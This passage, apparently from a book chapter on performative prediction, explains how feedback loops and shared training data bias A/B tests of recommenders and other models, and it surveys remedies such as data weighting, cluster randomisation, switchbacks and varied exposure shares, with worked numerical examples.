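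Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general version of this. They measure regret, the reward a system loses by not always choosing the best option. A greedy system's regret grows in proportion to the number of visits, T, when it runs alone, but its expected regret stays below a constant when it shares data with a system that explores. The test then picks the worse system, and the measured gap in regret between the two grows only like log T, while the true gap grows like T.

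The error doesn't always change which system wins. Li and colleagues prove, for two common families of algorithm, that the better system still scores higher on average if the other is worse because it explores too much. They assume that all users have the same tastes. If each user had a separate model, the two systems could learn little from each other.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the distortion symbiosis bias. (An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a system.) They simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, and tested four recommenders against each other in pairs. In the worst cases, sharing data made the measured rate at which users took up items nearly ten times too high. The bias often shrank as a recommender's share of users grew, as one would expect if the recommender was benefiting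 from its rival's exploration.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a commercial recommender with millions of users. The company had randomly assigned some countries to a version that promoted recently published content. Engagement with recent content also rose in untreated countries, especially those where people's interests overlapped more with those in treated countries. Shared training data would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because similar countries follow the same fashions, and they acknowledge that the analysis isn't fully rigorous.

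### What it costs to keep the data apart

A company can train each system on data from its own users only. Brennan and colleagues explain that this is the right separation because the loop between a system and its own data is part of the system's effect and belongs in the test, while the loop between the two systems exists only because of the test. Freezing both models during the test would remove both kinds of loop.

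However, each system then has less data than it would if everyone used it. In a simple theoretical model with half the users in each group, Brennan and colleagues calculate that separation removes only half of the original bias if a user's data are equally useful to both systems.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes weighting the data instead of dividing them. A classifier estimates the probability q that each record came from the treatment group. If a share p of users is in that group, the record has a weight of q/p in the treatment model's training data and (1 − q)/(1 − p) in the control model's.

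Suppose half of users are in the treatment group and half are in the control group. Long videos make up 80% of what the treatment group sees and 40% of what the control group sees, so they make up 60% of the pooled records. Two thirds of the long-video records came from the treatment group, so every long-video record gets a weight of (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3 in the treatment model. A quarter of the short-video records came from the treatment group, so every short-video record gets a weight of (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. The weighted share of long videos is then 0.6 × 4/3 = 80%, as it would be if everyone had the treatment. Si proves that, of all weights that restore the right mix, these have the smallest average square, so they waste the least data.

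To compare methods, Si simulated a video platform with 1.28 million users and repeated the test 100 times. The two systems differed slightly in how much weight they gave to whether people finish a video. The table gives the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column comes from tests in which the two systems were identical.

| Training during the test | Bias, half of users treated | Spread | Bias, a fifth treated | Spread | False alarms at the 5% level |
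|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Frozen models | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

When a fifth of users were treated, separating the groups' data left about as much bias as sharing the data, and the estimates had ten times the spread. False alarms are an even worse problem, because the usual significance test treats users as independent even though everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. Two identical systems trained on different users drift apart by chance, and the test doesn't account for this. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.1 points, but the actual spread was 1.5 points.

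Separate training also made recommendations slightly worse, by about 0.1% on the platform's own measure when half of users were treated and 0.5% when a fifth were. Li and colleagues add that companies run many tests at once, so training and storing separate networks for each would be expensive.

Weighting did much better, but it still gave false alarms too often and requires two models. Brennan and colleagues object that a company may find it hard to estimate how likely each system is to recommend each item. Si's classifier removed most of the bias even though it was barely better than guessing, but this was in a simulation with only ten features for each user-video pair.

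### Randomising whole regions or hospitals

If people in the same town or hospital affect each other but rarely affect people elsewhere, an organisation can randomise whole towns or hospitals. This estimates the effect of giving the model to everyone in a cluster, including effects that spread within it. In Brennan and colleagues' theoretical model, the share of the bias that remains equals the share of learning that crosses between clusters. In their simulation, cluster randomisation reduced bias less than separating the data did, but it didn't create a new bias by leaving the models with too little data.

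The main drawback is lower precision, because precision depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of people. Suppose 20% of patients are readmitted on average, but the underlying rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 500 patients in each hospital, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The observed rates therefore have a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.5 points. With ten hospitals in each group, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.6 points.

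| Design | Patients | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise individual patients | 10,000 | 0.8 |
| Randomise 20 hospitals, 500 patients each | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| Randomise 20 hospitals, 50,000 patients each | 1,000,000 | 1.3 |
| Randomise 40 hospitals, 250 patients each | 10,000 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of hospitals helps more than multiplying the number of patients by 100. With 500 patients per hospital, the trial would need about 76 hospitals and 38,000 patients to match the precision of individual randomisation. With 20 hospitals and 10,000 patients, it would usually miss an effect smaller than about three percentage points. Comparing each hospital with its own record from the previous year can recover some of the lost precision. But a company with only one treated city and one untreated city cannot tell the effect of its app from an ordinary difference between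 the two.

### Switching the system on and off

A company that operates in only one city can run a switchback experiment, turning the app on for everyone on some days and off on others, in random order. This estimates the short-run effect of full deployment and would quickly reveal the jam on the side road. Here too, each day counts as a single observation, even with 10,000 drivers. If average trip times vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, ten days on and ten days off give a standard error of 3 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.3 minutes, which is small enough to detect a 10-minute delay easily.

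Effects that carry over from one period to the next distort the comparison. In an example from Li and colleagues, one system recommends a product, but the customer buys it after the company has switched to another system. The company could ignore the data from just after each switch, but it would then have to run the test longer.

Slow loops are a bigger problem. In the earlier video example with β = 0.5, the first model raises viewing from 10 minutes to 15, and repeated retraining raises it to 20. If the platform switches the model off after one round and starts afresh each time, it will measure a gain of 5 minutes, half the long-run gain. Longer periods would capture more of the loop, but fewer of them fit into a year.

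### Varying the share of people exposed

An organisation can also randomly vary the share of people who get a model from city to city. This estimates how the outcome depends on the share, and separates the effect on users from the effect on everyone else. In the traffic example, drivers without the app take 27.5 minutes in a city where 25% have it and 30 minutes in a city where nobody does. The 2.5-minute difference is entirely a spillover from other people's use. Each share needs its own cities, so testing five shares requires many more cities than testing two.

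Forecasting for adoption shares above those tested is risky. A straight line through the averages at 0% and 25% predicts a trip of under 14 minutes at full adoption, when the true figure is 40. A curve through the averages at 0%, 25% and 50% predicts 40 exactly, but only because trip times in the example follow a parabola. Trip times on real roads may not, because traffic can jam suddenly.

Many companies already increase a new system's share of cases in stages, to limit the damage if it fails. Li and colleagues suggest using these stages to check whether a test result was wrong about which system is better. If overall performance gets worse as the apparent winner serves more people, the result was probably wrong. This warning can come very late. In their simulation, a greedy system looked better than its rival throughout, and total regret rose sharply only when the greedy system was handling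 about 96% of cases, so a company that stopped at 90% would have missed the problem.

### Measuring a search engine from outside

All these designs need the cooperation of whoever runs the system. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment without it, reported in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that, for each Google search, chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding adverts. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the team collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data.

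The result that Google ranked first received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down to second. Moving it to third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. In the 3.2% of cases where Google normally showed a shopping box, the combination of adverts, shopping boxes and a drop of one place cut clicks on the first result by 66%. Swapping the top two results seemed to have an even larger effect on Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

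The experiment treats each search as a separate case, so the team had to assume that rearranging a page doesn't change how someone behaves in later searches. They kept the changes small for this reason. A Bing experiment in the European Commission's case against Google had stopped after a week because of the poorer results.

On average, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine trained on raw clicks would therefore get data supporting almost any order it showed. Quality still mattered, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in that position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

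The experiment measures how position affects clicks, which is only one part of a possible feedback loop. It can't measure how much Google uses those clicks to adjust its ranking, and 85 people are far too few to change the ranking for everyone else. Website owners also had no reason to respond. The participants were people the team knew or contacted by email, so they may not be typical.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then extend the result to a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google. They suppose that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site ranks in the top two, and that a change of layout would reduce those clicks by about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30% of the site's traffic. This assumes that changing the layout for everybody would have the same effect per search as changing it for single searches. But some shoppers might go straight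 to the site, which would reduce the loss, or the site might get worse as its income fell, which would increase it.

### When everyone is affected

Some effects reach everyone, so there is no control group. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the forecasts that worried Morgenstern were single public statements about the whole economy, unlike a model's separate predictions about individuals. An economist can't withhold a public forecast from a random half of the economy and expect that half to be unaffected.

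A model that a whole market uses creates the same difficulty. Suppose every lender in a country relies on one credit score. A lender could ignore the score for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and see how many repay. But those applicants' credit histories, and perhaps their jobs and house prices, already reflect years of decisions that other lenders based on the score. The trial would measure the effect of one lender ignoring the score, not what lending would be like without it. Slow effects can also make a trial impractical. If a recommender changes people's tastes over ten years, a control group must avoid the recommender for ten years, along with any friends, writers or shops it has influenced.

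Differences in timing can provide some evidence. McLean and Pontiff could separate the effect of publication from market-wide events because the stock-market predictors they studied became public at different times. That comparison isn't possible for a single score that every lender adopted in the same year.

Analysts can also look for accidental variation in one part of the loop. *Performative Power* (2022) does this without a new experiment by using Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier study of search advertising. In that study, showing an advert in the top slot instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, or 21% more than the second slot's usual rate. An analyst would still need to estimate separately how those clicks affect later rankings and how advertisers respond.

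Combining such estimates can give a very imprecise answer. In Hardt's model of retraining, the long-run outcome is 1/(1 − β) times what it would be without feedback, provided β is between −1 and 1. If the separate estimates put β between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome is between 1.7 and 2.5 times as large. If they put β between 0.8 and 1, an equally narrow range, the outcome is at least five times as large and could grow without limit.

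Researchers can use simulations like the one of Italian traffic to explore full adoption, which they could not impose on a real city. These simulations depend on real responses, which are much easier to measure while some cities or lenders still don't use the model.
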